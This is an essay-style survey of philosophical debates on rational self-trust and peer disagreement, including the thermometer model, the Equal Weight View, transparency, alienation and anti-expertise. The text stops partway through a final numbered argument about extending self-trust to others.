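# Rational self-trust and the limits of treating one's own judgment as an instrument

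## What does it mean to treat your own judgment as an instrument?

Rational self-trust is reasonable reliance on one's own faculties and judgments without prior independent proof that they are reliable. Everyone relies on memory, perception and reasoning in this way, but epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) disagree about how far this is reasonable. Much of the debate concerns cases where someone who seems as competent as you considers the same question and reaches a different answer. Some philosophers think you should then treat your own judgment like a thermometer reading, which counts only as far as the thermometer is reliable. Others think nobody can fully take that attitude toward their own mind, or that nobody has to.

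The usual example is a restaurant bill. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five people who finish dinner and agree to tip 20 percent and split the total evenly. You and a friend each do the sum in your head. You become highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times and nearly always agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you have. Tonight neither of you is unusually tired, has had more wine or coffee than the other, or felt more or less sure than usual about the calculation. Christensen thinks it is clear that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, though he grants that this is less obvious, that you should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

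Credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Reliability is how often a person or instrument gives the right answer to questions of a given kind. The two can differ. For example, you might have credence 0.95 in your answer to a sum, even though you get sums of that kind right only seven times in ten.

Your friend at the restaurant is an epistemic peer, meaning someone you judged, before the disagreement, as likely as you to be right on the question. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010) sets a stricter standard, on which peers share literally all their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions that matter for interpreting it. Real pairs of people rarely if ever meet that standard. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) doesn't require equal abilities. It counts someone as your peer if you think that, should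 the two of you disagree, you are equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. This definition fits the restaurant case better, because you judge your friend a peer based on your even track records, and nobody has compared the diners' intelligence.

You can look at your answer of $43 in two ways. From the first-person standpoint, you are working out how much everyone owes, so you consider the total, the tip and the number of diners, not your own psychology. From the third-person standpoint, your arriving at $43 is a fact about you that may indicate the truth about the bill. Christensen compares this to the way a watch indicates the time. Suppose your year-old watch reads 4:10, and your friend's watch, the same make and age with the same good record, reads 4:20. You now have equally good evidence that her watch is fast and that yours is slow, and the fact that one of them is yours makes no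 difference.

### The thermometer model

The thermometer model treats a believer as a device with a certain chance of being right. David Enoch calls this device a "truthometer", though he rejects the model as a complete account of how to regard oneself. We routinely apply the model to other people. You take a forecaster's prediction of rain as evidence of rain because her predictions tend to coincide with rain. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, remarks that you take red litmus paper as evidence of acid for the same reason. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) raises the harder question of whether you should view your own faculties and another person's as a third party would, like two thermometers on a wall.

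If you should, simple probability gives the answer to a disagreement. Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. Let your reliability on such questions be a and your friend's be b, suppose the two answers start out equally likely, and suppose that your errors are independent of hers. You can disagree in only two ways. Either you are right and she is wrong, which has probability a(1−b), or she is right and you are wrong, which has probability b(1−a). The chance that you are right, given that you disagree, is therefore

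a(1−b) / [a(1−b) + b(1−a)].

If both reliabilities are 0.8, this is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.50. If yours is 0.8 and hers is 0.7, it is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Counting outcomes over 100 questions makes it easier to see where the numbers come from. The last row changes one assumption, for reasons explained below.

| Your reliability and hers | Both right | Only you right | Only she right | Both wrong | Chance you are right when you disagree |
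|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8, independent errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.7, independent errors | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 and 0.7, many shared errors | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |

For peers the result is 0.50 at any level of reliability short of perfection. Two people who are right 99 times in 100 will disagree far less often than two people who are right 55 times in 100, but when they do disagree, they should be just as unsure who is right. Christensen says of the restaurant case that having been right 99 percent of the time gives you virtually no reason to blame your friend when her record is as good.

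The restriction to two answers guarantees that when two people disagree, exactly one of them is right. Without it, both can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students who compare the homework problems they answered differently and find that each was right 40 percent of the time and both were wrong the other 20 percent. A student in that position should give each answer a credence of 0.40. Both people can also be wrong about the restaurant bill, since the correct share might be $44, so "equal credence" there means giving $43 and $45 the same credence, a little under one half each.

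Independence of errors matters less between exact peers than one might expect. If you and your friend tend to get the same sums wrong, you will disagree less often, but when you do disagree, you will still each be right equally often. If one of you is more reliable, shared errors make that person more likely to be right when you disagree. In the last row of the table, you are still right 80 times and she is still right 70 times, but you now both get 15 questions wrong, so she can correct you on only 5.

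The assumption of even starting odds is the philosophically important one. When two equally reliable people give opposite answers, their answers cancel, and your probability stays where your other evidence had put it, whether that was 0.5 or 0.95, as long as reliability doesn't vary with which answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. You believe that global warming is happening, and you think that Taylor, whose opinion you have yet to hear, is as likely as you are to judge the matter correctly. Yet you also think that if Taylor turns out to deny it, the odds are 95 to 5 that you are right. In the entry's terms, Taylor is your "likelihood peer" but not your "conditional peer". On the thermometer model, you may hold this view only if the 0.95 comes from something other than the judgment you are now comparing with Taylor's. Otherwise, you have counted the same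 thermometer twice. Most of the dispute over peer disagreement can be framed as a question about what a person may use to set those starting odds.

So accepting the thermometer model does not by itself commit anyone to meeting a peer halfway. Roush's *Second Guessing* reaches the same conclusion by another route. She says your confidence in a claim should match how reliable you believe you are on such claims, and she applies this rule impartially to you and to others. But she argues that the belief that an equally reliable peer disagrees, as philosophers typically state it, is incoherent in her framework, so rules of coherence cannot settle what to do without more information about the case.

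### Positions on disagreement

A peer's disagreement is a kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you have judged the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot in a small unpressurised plane working out whether she has enough fuel. Signs that she is short of oxygen give her reason to doubt her calculation, but they aren't evidence of how much fuel is in the tank. Similarly, your friend's figure of $45 gives you reason to suspect your arithmetic but adds no information to the printed bill.

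Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer requires a substantial change of credence. It is appealing because other people's opinions serve as a check on mistakes you cannot detect yourself. The view has been heavily criticised over the past two decades. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, notes that one critic has published its obituary and another has declared that there is no hope for it. He thinks it is still unsettled whether evidence about your reliability should change your opinion on the original question, but he argues that if it should, conciliationism probably follows.

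The Equal Weight View is the form of conciliationism that gives a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga's rule is that when you learn of a disagreement, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given to being right in a disagreement under those circumstances, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have put the chance that she is the mistaken one in a hot-weather disagreement at 80 percent. When such a disagreement occurs, you should think it 80 percent likely that she is mistaken. The rule therefore also applies to people you consider better or worse judges than yourself, and the 0.63 above is an instance of it.

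Many writers equate equal weight with splitting the difference. In Kelly's illustration, an agnostic with credence 0.5 that God exists meets an atheist with credence 0.1, and on this view both should move to 0.3. Averaging is often a fair approximation, but it can go wrong. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines someone who feels surer than 0.92 of a claim but settles on 0.92 because she knows that she makes mistakes. She then learns that a peer, who presumably made a similar allowance, arrived at 0.91. The near-agreement is evidence that she has not made a mistake this time, so her credence should rise above 0.92, but averaging would lower it.

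The steadfast view is that one may sometimes, but not always, keep one's credence unchanged or nearly so when a peer disagrees. Feldman and Warfield found no contributor to their collection who held that people can always safely ignore a peer. Christensen reports that even opponents of conciliationism typically concede that one should become less confident when a peer calculates a different share of a restaurant bill. They resist extending this concession from mental arithmetic to politics, philosophy and religion.

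Christensen argues that the two camps really divide over a rule he calls Independence, which says that you must assess a critic's reliability without using the reasoning under dispute. The rule is meant to block the reply "the share is $43, she says $45, so she is wrong and I can ignore her", which anyone could use against any number of experts. It still allows some dismissals. Christensen varies the story so that your friend announces shares of $450, more than the whole bill. He argues that you can hold your ground here without violating Independence, because checking that a share does not exceed the total is far safer than mental arithmetic, and you have no sign that your friend made that check. This reason rests on the kind of reasoning you used, so it would favour her just as much if you had been the one to say $450. Independence is itself disputed as a general rule.

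Kelly offers his Total Evidence View as an alternative to equal weight. It holds that what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence, and that neither always prevails. He agrees that when two equally good thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should trust neither more than the other. But the readings are all the evidence those owners have. Two jurors who disagree also have everything they heard at the trial, and Kelly sees no reason for them to disregard it once each has learned the other's opinion. His best example is a mathematician who has found a valid proof and correctly recognised it as one, but whose colleague rejects it. She should lose some confidence, since even good reasoners cannot be certain that they have reasoned well, but a valid proof is very strong evidence and one colleague's mistake does not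 cancel it. Christensen answers that conciliation is the correct response to only one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and was never meant to undo earlier mistakes. A person who misread the evidence and then compromised can still be criticised for the misreading.

### Three claims about self-trust

People who defend trust in their own judgment may be defending any of three claims. The first is unavoidable use, which means that you have to use your own judgment to reach any conclusion. The second is default entitlement, which means that you may trust your judgment until you have reason to doubt it, without first proving it reliable. The third and boldest is extra weight, which means that your judgment deserves more weight than an equally reliable person's simply because it is yours. Arguments for unavoidable use are strong, but they are easily mistaken for arguments for extra weight.

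The restaurant case shows that you can use your own judgment, as you must, without giving it extra weight. After your friend says $45, you have only your own mind to decide with. You remember that her record is as good as yours, judge that such a record is relevant, notice that neither of you is drunk, and infer that she is no more likely to have slipped than you are. Every step uses your own judgment, yet you conclude that $43 and $45 deserve equal credence. Christensen, who defends that conclusion, accepts that you must assess the disagreement from within your own perspective and with your own beliefs, but he denies that your judgment deserves extra weight.

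Default entitlement doesn't close the gap either. Before your friend spoke, you were entitled to be confident in $43 without checking it on a calculator, and she was entitled to be confident in $45. That entitlement lasts only until there is reason for doubt, and your disagreement gives both of you a reason to doubt your answers.

Feeling the force of your own reasoning for $43, but not of hers, does not justify giving your answer extra weight, though a defender of extra weight might say it does. Christensen tests this idea on two weather forecasters with equal records and the same data. Suppose they are asked in advance who would be more likely to be wrong if one said 55 percent and the other 45. Each should say that both are equally likely. Each also knows in advance that, if this happens, their own reasoning will seem convincing to them. They have already allowed for this, so when the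 disagreement arrives, finding their reasoning convincing gives them no reason to favor their own forecast.

Some philosophers hold that you may favour your own judgment over someone else's, but they rely on a further premise. According to Feldman and Warfield's summary, Ralph Wedgwood contends that it is rational to have a "fundamental trust" in your own moral intuitions that you cannot have in anyone else's, and that both parties to a moral disagreement may therefore favour their own side. This claim about the difference between your own mind and other minds needs its own defence. Having to use your own judgment doesn't provide that defence, because in the restaurant example that judgment includes the memory that your friend has been right as often as you.

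## Why can a thinker not step wholly outside their own judgment?

In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), David Enoch argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves merely as truthometers, and that the contrary idea is the main motivation for the Equal Weight View. Someone drawn to the thermometer model might see the need to use their own judgment as only a practical nuisance, and think that with enough care they could treat every judgment they make as a reading from a device of known reliability. Four arguments bear on Enoch's claim that we cannot do this. They are easy to confuse because they all depend on the difference between having a belief and looking at it from outside, but they prove different things.

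### The regress of readings

Suppose you try to treat your answer at the restaurant purely as an instrument reading. You note that you got $43 and that you get sums like this right nine times in ten, and you conclude that the share is probably $43. Both premises are about you, but the conclusion is about the bill, and you have to draw it. You could try to treat that step as a reading too, by noting that you concluded from your record that the share is probably $43, and that your conclusions from track records are usually right. But you have to draw a conclusion from those premises as well. However often you repeat this, there is always one judgment that you have made and not merely recorded.

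In *Disagreement and alienation*, Marušić and White (2023) make the same point about evidence in general. People don't ordinarily reason "I believe this evidence supports p, I am fairly reliable about such things, so p is probably true", and nobody could always reason that way. At some point a thinker has to avow their conviction, which means drawing the conclusion instead of turning it into another premise about how likely they are to be right.

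Enoch argues that you cannot eliminate the first-person standpoint from forming and revising beliefs. You still rely on it when you defer to something else. If you put a bill through a calculator and accept whatever it displays, you have judged that calculators are reliable, that you typed in the right total and that you read the display correctly. You may have excellent grounds for these judgments, but you still have to assess those grounds yourself.

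The regress shows that you can't avoid using your own judgment, and it is about as secure as a philosophical argument gets. At every moment, you are making some judgment that you are not, at that moment, treating as an instrument reading. It doesn't follow that there is some judgment you can never treat as a reading. You can examine your arithmetic while relying on your memory, and your memory while relying on your diary. The regress also doesn't limit the content of the judgment you rely on, which could be that your friend is exactly as likely to be right as you are.

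### Transparency

Work on how people know their own beliefs suggests that even a single current belief is hard to treat as an instrument reading. Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you don't search your mind for an opinion. You think about governments and armies, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran built an account of self-knowledge on this observation. In his terms, the question "do I believe p?" is transparent to the question "is p true?", because from the first-person standpoint you answer the first by answering the second. He doesn't claim that the two questions mean the same thing. The first is about a person even when p is about the weather, and a biographer could answer it about their subject without having any view on p.

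In *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Marcus and Schwenkler describe the natural reasoning that leads people to the rival view. On this reasoning, a belief is a psychological state, so you must observe or detect it to know that you have it, much as you find out what other people believe by watching what they do.

Moran thinks that this picture covers only some of the questions people ask about their own minds. He distinguishes theoretical questions, which you answer by discovering what state you are in, from deliberative questions, which you answer by making up your mind. "I don't know what I think of the proposal" can express either. You may have formed a view last week and forgotten it, in which case evidence about yourself would help, or you may have no view yet and need to read the proposal. Successful deliberation ends in what Moran calls an avowal, a statement of your belief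 that also commits you to its being true. A person can also attribute a belief to herself purely on evidence. For example, a patient might accept from her analyst's explanation of her behaviour that she believes her brother betrayed her, although she finds no reason to think so when she considers what he did. Her report may be accurate, but she can't avow the belief, and Moran argues that no amount of further evidence about herself would enable her to. He compares this to settling a question by tossing a coin and then tossing again "to make sure", which shows that the first toss settled nothing. In the same way, if you treat your having reached a conclusion as a clue to what you might believe, you haven't yet reached it.

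Moran's account helps to explain Moore's paradox. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* quotes G. E. Moore's original example, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence could easily be true, since people forget where they have been, and someone else could sensibly say the same thing about Moore, but he could not sensibly assert it himself. This would be puzzling if he learned about his own beliefs only by observation, because he could then learn from a ticket stub that he went, learn from his own behaviour that he didn't believe it, and report both findings. On Moran's account, once he concludes that he went, he has answered the question of whether he believes it.

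While you are settling a question, you can't regard your answer as just one more fact about a certain person. This concerns how you settle what you believe and has no bearing on how often you are right. A bad forecaster and an excellent one will both consider the clouds if you ask them whether they think it will rain. Answering this way doesn't stop you from looking back a minute later, noting that you concluded it would rain, and asking how often such conclusions of yours come true.

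Lasonen-Aarnio holds that asking yourself what you think about a matter can be a legitimate way to gain more evidence about it. If you don't know what evidence Faye has, but you know that she is confident in p and that she proportions her beliefs to her evidence very well, you have some reason to think that her evidence supports p. You can reason the same way about yourself when you still hold an opinion but have forgotten your grounds for it. If you are sure that a museum closes on Mondays but can't remember how you know, your confidence is a sign that you once read it somewhere.

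### Alienation

Marušić and White accept that people can treat their own convictions as evidence, but they think there is something wrong with doing so. They are arguing against the Equal Weight View and the Independence rule behind it. At the restaurant, that rule means you may not reason from the arithmetic itself, only from your record at sums and the fact that you took the arithmetic to support $43. You still have your conviction and have found no error in it, but you now treat it as a piece of information, and it no longer gives your answer to the question of what everyone owes. Marušić and White call this self-alienation. Your judgment is no longer part of the point of view from which you are trying to find out the truth.

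They think this is especially clear if you hear your peer's opinion before you look at the evidence. You then look, and feel inclined to the opposite conclusion. If you follow the Equal Weight View, you will recognise that inclination as yours but not endorse it.

A defender of equal weight could reply that you don't have to treat your current conviction as evidence, because you can use only your past judgment, the fact that you worked out $43 before your friend spoke. Marušić and White answer that it's unclear why this fact should matter unless you are still somewhat inclined to think the sum comes to $43. If you had abandoned that assessment, they say, you would have no reason to give it any weight, let alone equal weight.

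This answer seems too strict. Suppose you find "$43 each" in last month's diary, in your own handwriting, and remember nothing about the calculation. You now have no inclination either way about the sum. The entry is still decent evidence of what everyone owed, because you are good at sums. You would stop relying on it if you found a mistake in the working on the next page. So your past judgment can count as evidence as long as you haven't found it wrong, which is less than Marušić and White require.

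They also discuss a thought experiment by Earl Conee that seems to make the third-person standpoint irresistible. Conee asks us to imagine a proposition, X, that experts have long disputed. The experts on each side are equally able and well informed, and they know each other's reasons. From this description alone, nobody has better reason to think X true than to think it untrue. Conee says it makes no difference if you then learn that you are one of the experts who affirm X.

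Marušić and White reply that you might learn you are one of the experts in two ways. You might learn it by finding out what X is. Suppose X is the claim that free will is compatible with determinism, and you are a leading expert who has defended it. You now have all your arguments in view, and it would be natural to think you have better reason to affirm X than to deny it, because the arguments for X strike you as better and not because you count your own belief as superior evidence. Alternatively, you might learn that you are one of the experts without learning what X is. Conee's verdict is then plausible, but you have been cut off from every reason you have for believing X. Real disagreements resemble this second case only if learning that a peer disagrees ought to cut you off from your reasons in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

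They are right that the case can't by itself establish equal weight. But it does establish that a belief's being yours is no reason to think it true, which they never deny. The reading on which you find out what X is also gives you less than it appears to, because your opponent finds out what X is too, and her arguments strike her as better. Christensen's two forecasters are in the same position, since each knew in advance that their own reasoning would seem convincing.

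Marušić and White also think the Independence rule overreacts to the risk of dismissing critics unfairly. People often check for mistakes by going over the reasoning itself. From your own point of view, asking whether you have reasoned badly is normally much the same as asking whether the evidence supports your conclusion. Marušić and White make an exception for someone who has reason to believe that something, such as a drug, has thoroughly impaired her ability to think straight.

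#### Reasoning with someone

Kelly's Total Evidence View largely avoids self-alienation, because on the most natural reading you weigh your peer's opinion against the original evidence, not against the fact that you found it convincing. Marušić and White object that it alienates you from your peer instead. Suppose you and I are trying to work out who stole some jewels. We have the same clues, but you think it was the butler and I think it was the nephew. If I treat your belief as evidence that the butler did it, I am treating you as another clue, like the footprints in the garden. You don't see yourself that way, because your reason for suspecting the butler is the footprints, not your own belief. We are trying to reach a shared conclusion for reasons we both accept, and the fact that you believe something can't be one of those reasons. Marušić and White therefore say that I can either reason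 with you or use your psychology as a source of information, but not both at once.

They call their alternative the Interpersonal Reasoning View. When people inquire together, only the original evidence bears on what they should conclude, and if they disagree, they should review that evidence together before either settles on a conclusion. So you should suspend judgment on this view, unlike on a steadfast one, but for a reason that isn't evidence about the disputed question. They use an example from Mark Schroeder to show that such reasons exist. Your doctor sends a growth on your skin for testing. Your earlier growths were all benign, so you have good grounds for thinking this one is too, but it makes sense not to make up your mind until the lab reports, even though the fact that a report is coming isn't evidence either way. Similarly, your partner's dissent means that the inquiry isn't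 over, and you owe it to her to consider her reasons.

Marušić and White extend this beyond people who are working together. If you read a paper by the philosopher David Lewis and still find his conclusion unconvincing after much effort, they think you would be changing the subject if you revised your view because someone as good as Lewis believed the conclusion. Lewis did not offer the fact that his arguments convinced him as a further argument.

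They also criticise the example that led Kelly to give up his earlier view that someone who has read the evidence correctly may hold firm. You prove a famous conjecture alone and show the proof to one colleague after another, until the entire mathematical community has pronounced it unsound. Kelly concludes that you should lose confidence. Marušić and White note that none of these "extremely terse naysayers" gives a reason. In real life, mathematicians would point to the line where they think the proof fails. If your colleagues refused to explain themselves, you might have to treat their verdicts as evidence, but only because your relations with them had already broken down.

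The economist Robin Hanson objected to Marušić's view on *Minds Almost Meeting*, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, in an episode called *Disagreement and alienation*. Hanson said that other people's opinions are relevant evidence and that he couldn't see how anyone could declare them irrelevant. He also pointed out that people constantly have to act before a conversation is over. You can ask what to think at any point in a discussion, however many reasons you have exchanged, and most disagreements never end in agreement. Marušić advised talking some more. When Hanson asked what one should think now, Callard answered that there may be no great answer for someone who doesn't yet know what to think. Marušić later defended the distinction behind the paper by saying that you can reason with another person but not with a thermometer.

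Hanson's position is the stronger one when a decision is due. The diners have to pay tonight, and "go over the bill together" is excellent advice that doesn't tell them what to do if they still disagree afterwards. Callard's best point was narrower: you can't count the fact that you believe something as an extra reason to believe it, on top of the reasons that led you to it, because that would be a kind of bootstrapping. This is true, but the thermometer model implies it too, since counting a thermometer's reading twice is also an error. The point also doesn't carry over neatly to other people's beliefs, because your friend did the sum separately and her answer can reveal a slip that your own confidence would not.

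Marušić describes in a postscript to the paper how he first argued that belief is a commitment, like a promise, and that people who regard their beliefs as psychological facts evade responsibility for them. When he presented this in 2016, Baron Reed objected that you should let a belief go if you have reason to think it is mistaken, whereas you should keep a promise even when you are tempted to break it. Marušić found this devastating, and the paper took its present form after White suggested that the real problem with alienation is that it prevents people from reasoning together. But Reed's objection still has some force against the final version. If a friend's different answer is a reason to suspect your arithmetic, a little distance from your own arithmetic may be just what you need. The alienation argument shows that detachment has a drawback and needs a justification, but not that it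 can never be justified.

### The reversed thermometer

A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high is as useful as an accurate one once you know about the fault. A yes-or-no device that is wrong eight times in ten is also useful, because you can take the opposite of what it indicates and be right eight times in ten. A device that is right half the time is useless. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, draw this distinction for human faculties. An unreliable faculty doesn't track the truth particularly well, while an anti-reliable one tends to get things wrong. They argue that learning a faculty is unreliable calls for a very different response from learning it is anti-reliable.

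You can easily think of another person as an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs on a subject are reliably wrong. In Egan and Elga's example, a geologist, Professor X, studies the track record of a Professor Z and finds that Z's geological beliefs are highly inaccurate. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change her opinions about geology so that they are no longer so inaccurate. Once she has done so, she can still say that she used to be an anti-expert, but she can't reasonably keep her current opinions while believing that they are mostly false.

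An extreme case shows why. Suppose I know my credence c in p, and I am certain that p is true exactly when c is below one half. If c is below one half, I know that it is, so I must be certain that p is true. My credence should then be 1, which is not below one half. If c is one half or more, I must likewise be certain that p is false, so my credence should be 0, which is below one half. Whatever credence I have, I should have a different one, so no coherent credence is available.

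The same holds when I am uncertain about p. If I know that my credence in p is c, and I think the probability of p given that I have that credence is f(c), then coherence requires that c = f(c). Whether any value of c satisfies this depends on what I believe about my own reliability.

| What I think about my credence c | Probability of p, given c | Coherent credence |
|---|---|---|
| It is no guide to the truth | 0.5 whatever c is | 0.5 |
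| It is a reversed guide, with no sudden jump | 1 − c | 0.5 |
| It is a reversed guide that jumps at one half | 0.8 if c is below 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | None |
| It is an infallible reversed guide that jumps at one half | 1 if c is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |

So I can accept that my judgment on some question is worthless and settle at a credence of 0.5. I can even accept mild anti-reliability, as in the second row, but only by moving to the one credence at which it does no harm. The paradox arises when the probability jumps past every value that would have matched my credence.

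Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken someone can reasonably think she is about a subject. A short calculation shows why some limit must exist. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If I know that my credence in a claim is c, then my expected score is c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c², which simplifies to c(1 − c). This is never more than 0.25, the score of someone who gives every claim a credence of 0.5. I can expect someone else to do worse than this. If my credence in a claim is 0.1 and yours is 0.9, I expect your score to be 0.73.

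#### Ways out of the paradox

Philosophers have tried to escape the puzzle by giving up different assumptions. Conee devised an early version using outright belief. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe that their brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't, and someone puts it on her head. Conee thought that she should suspend judgment about whether her brain is in that state. But if she does, she doesn't believe that it is, and given what she knows about the device, it follows that it is. According to Raleigh, Conee answered that she need not draw this inference. Roy Sorensen considered that too low a standard of rationality. He held that she should instead refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. Raleigh doubts that this response is always available. His example is the thought "I am not in this total current mental state", where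 "this" refers to a state that includes the thought itself. He argues that a thinker can deduce by reflection alone that her position on whether to believe it is unstable, so there is no empirical evidence for her to reject.

It is more promising to give up the assumption that I know my own credence exactly. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, argues that even an ideally rational person with flawless introspection should not be absolutely certain that it was flawless. In one of his examples, doubting one's own credence seems to be required as well as allowed. Suppose reputable psychologists tell you that you, like millions of others, probably have a credence of about 0.0001 that you are the Messiah. Very few people with that credence can be the Messiah, so you should think that if you do have it, the true probability is less than one in a million. You would then regard a credence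 that you may actually have as far too high. This is coherent as long as you think it unlikely that you have that credence.

The better a thinker knows their own credences, the less they can coherently distrust them. In another of Christensen's examples, he is planning a walk in London and suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather. He thinks that if his credence in sunshine is 0.8, the real probability is 0.6, and he is 90 percent sure that his credence is 0.8. Coherence then requires his credence to be between 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) and 0.64 (0.1 more). If it is actually 0.8, he is incoherent, because he has ignored what he takes to be evidence of his optimism. Christensen concludes that Egan and Elga's theorem depends on an assumption we should reject, but he accepts their essential insight that it is hard to be coherent, to be confident and accurate about one's own credences, and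 to have a low opinion of them all at once.

Others allow still more self-doubt. Roush argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not expose one to a sure loss in betting, and that uncertainty about them can be advantageous in cases such as implicit bias. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) describes cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

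Christensen shows that the reversed thermometer does not justify a special respect for one's own opinions, although it seems to provide the strongest support for it because its conclusion looks like a proof that you must think well of them. Suppose he suspects his wife of optimism instead of himself. He thinks that if her credence in sunshine is 0.8, the real probability is 0.6, and he is 90 percent sure that her credence is 0.8. His own credence must again lie between 0.54 and 0.64. If it is in fact close to 0.8, he is incoherent in the same way as before, whether or not he realises that it matches hers. In both cases, he fails to take account of evidence that he considers relevant. You owe your own beliefs no extra deference, though the problem arises more often with them than with someone else's because your own credence always matches itself.

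### How much of yourself can you treat as an instrument?

These arguments rule out a complete third-person view of yourself. You can't treat every judgment as an instrument reading, because you need a judgment to interpret the readings. You can't settle a question while regarding your answer as merely a fact about someone. And if you know what your final opinion is, you can't hold it while thinking it is probably false.

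A thinker can still treat some of their own judgments as instrument readings. Suppose that whenever you leave a certain station you have a strong feeling about whether to turn left or right, and that this feeling has been wrong on 40 of the last 50 occasions. Today you feel you should turn left. You can treat the feeling as evidence for the opposite direction and be 80 percent confident that you should turn right. That conclusion is itself a judgment you make, based on your record and the assumption that the streets haven't changed. You don't have to consider yourself an anti-expert about the way home, because you now believe it is to the right. If your corrected answers also turn out to be usually wrong, you can correct those. You never have to hold a final opinion that you expect to be false.

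You can also treat a whole faculty this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes how Descartes doubted the reliability of sense perception, the source of all his empirical beliefs, instead of questioning those beliefs one by one. When he persuaded himself that he might be dreaming, he lost his belief that he had hands. Even this sweeping doubt had to rely on his reasoning, which he was using to assess his senses.

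The restaurant dispute requires much less detachment than that. You need to stand back from only one piece of mental arithmetic, and neither the regress nor transparency prevents this. You cannot treat your whole self as a thermometer, but the Equal Weight View requires you to do so only for the judgment in dispute.

The arguments also don't determine how much your answer should count. Suppose two diners in your position hear their friend's answer of $45. One then gives the two answers equal credence, and the other remains 80 percent confident in $43. Both have used their own judgment. Each can answer the question of what the share is by considering the bill and whatever else they take to bear on it, and each can coherently regard their new credence as right. Marušić and White would object to the first diner for treating a conviction as evidence, but they wouldn't side with the second, since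 they think both should put off a conclusion and redo the sum with their friend. Enoch also argues that you may come to trust a peer less because of the disagreement, but he needs further premises about how you assess the peer.

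## If you must trust yourself, must you trust others as much?

The regress of readings shows that everybody has to use their own judgment. Richard Foley thinks that once people see how little they can say in defence of that judgment, they come under pressure to trust other people's as well. Ralph Wedgwood starts from nearly the same fact and draws the opposite conclusion, that each of us may trust our own moral intuitions in a way that we can't trust anyone else's. If Wedgwood is right, the need to use your own judgment may justify giving it extra weight.

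### Trusting faculties you can't vindicate

Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argues that nobody can give an assurance of their own reliability without begging the question. Descartes tried to do so by using clear and distinct perception, roughly a priori insight, to prove that a good God exists, and then relying on God's goodness to show that such perception can be trusted. Foley thinks more recent attempts have the same problem. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that in the simplest cases we must take the objects of our beliefs to be their causes, so our beliefs can't be largely mistaken. But someone who doubts their reasoning in general has the same grounds for doubting the reasoning behind this argument, however good it is.

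Foley rejects the quick reply that sceptics who raise such doubts must presuppose that reasoning works, since they use it too. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our methods are reliable, apply them rigorously, and try to show that they produce evidence of their own unreliability. The attempt may fail, but it isn't incoherent.

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, agrees with Foley that a non-circular proof is unavailable. She thinks this is clearest for the ability to see that a step in an argument is valid and the short-term memory that holds the steps in mind, because any argument must use both. The idea of an a priori proof that perception is reliable is at least coherent, though she accepts Foley's view that there isn't one.

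Foley therefore needs a standard of rationality that people can meet without such a proof. For someone whose goal is to have accurate and comprehensive beliefs now, he counts a belief as rational if it would survive that person's own most severe criticism. Axel Gelfert, reviewing the book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* (2005), stresses the word "would". You can't make a belief rational by refusing to examine it. Suppose a man believes that his horoscope is accurate and that its predictions are vague enough to fit anybody. Even if he has never connected the two beliefs, his belief in the horoscope fails Foley's test because he would give it up if he did.

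A person can pass this test and still be badly wrong. If scientists kept a brain alive in a vat and fed it a consistent stream of false experiences, the brain could criticise its beliefs as severely as it liked and find nothing wrong. On Foley's account its beliefs would therefore be rational, although nearly all were false. Foley accepts this because he separates whether a belief is rational from whether it is knowledge. The same separation lets him say that someone can rationally reject their contemporaries' most cherished opinions.

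Fricker thinks Foley is too optimistic about how such self-examination will turn out. Foley discusses studies in which people commit predictable fallacies, and concludes that we can and must learn to do better. Fricker replies that reflection might instead throw doubt on our methods. She also thinks he says too little about why people may use their faculties before examining them, and she supplies a reason on his behalf. You can't have a duty to avoid something unless you can avoid it, and nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties. So nobody who forms beliefs can have a duty not to use them. As Fricker notes, this permits us to use our faculties only in a weak sense. It gives you no evidence that your faculties are reliable, and so no evidence that they are more reliable than your neighbour's.

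### From self-trust to trust in others

Allan Gibbard and Foley both argue that people who trust themselves in this way should extend similar trust to others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I trust my own faculties and opinions, and reasonably so, although I can't defend them without relying on them.
2. Other people's faculties are broadly like mine, and similar influences have shaped their opinions and my own.
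3. If I trust my faculties without independent proof, and other people's are alike in the respects that matter, I am inconsistent unless I trust theirs too.
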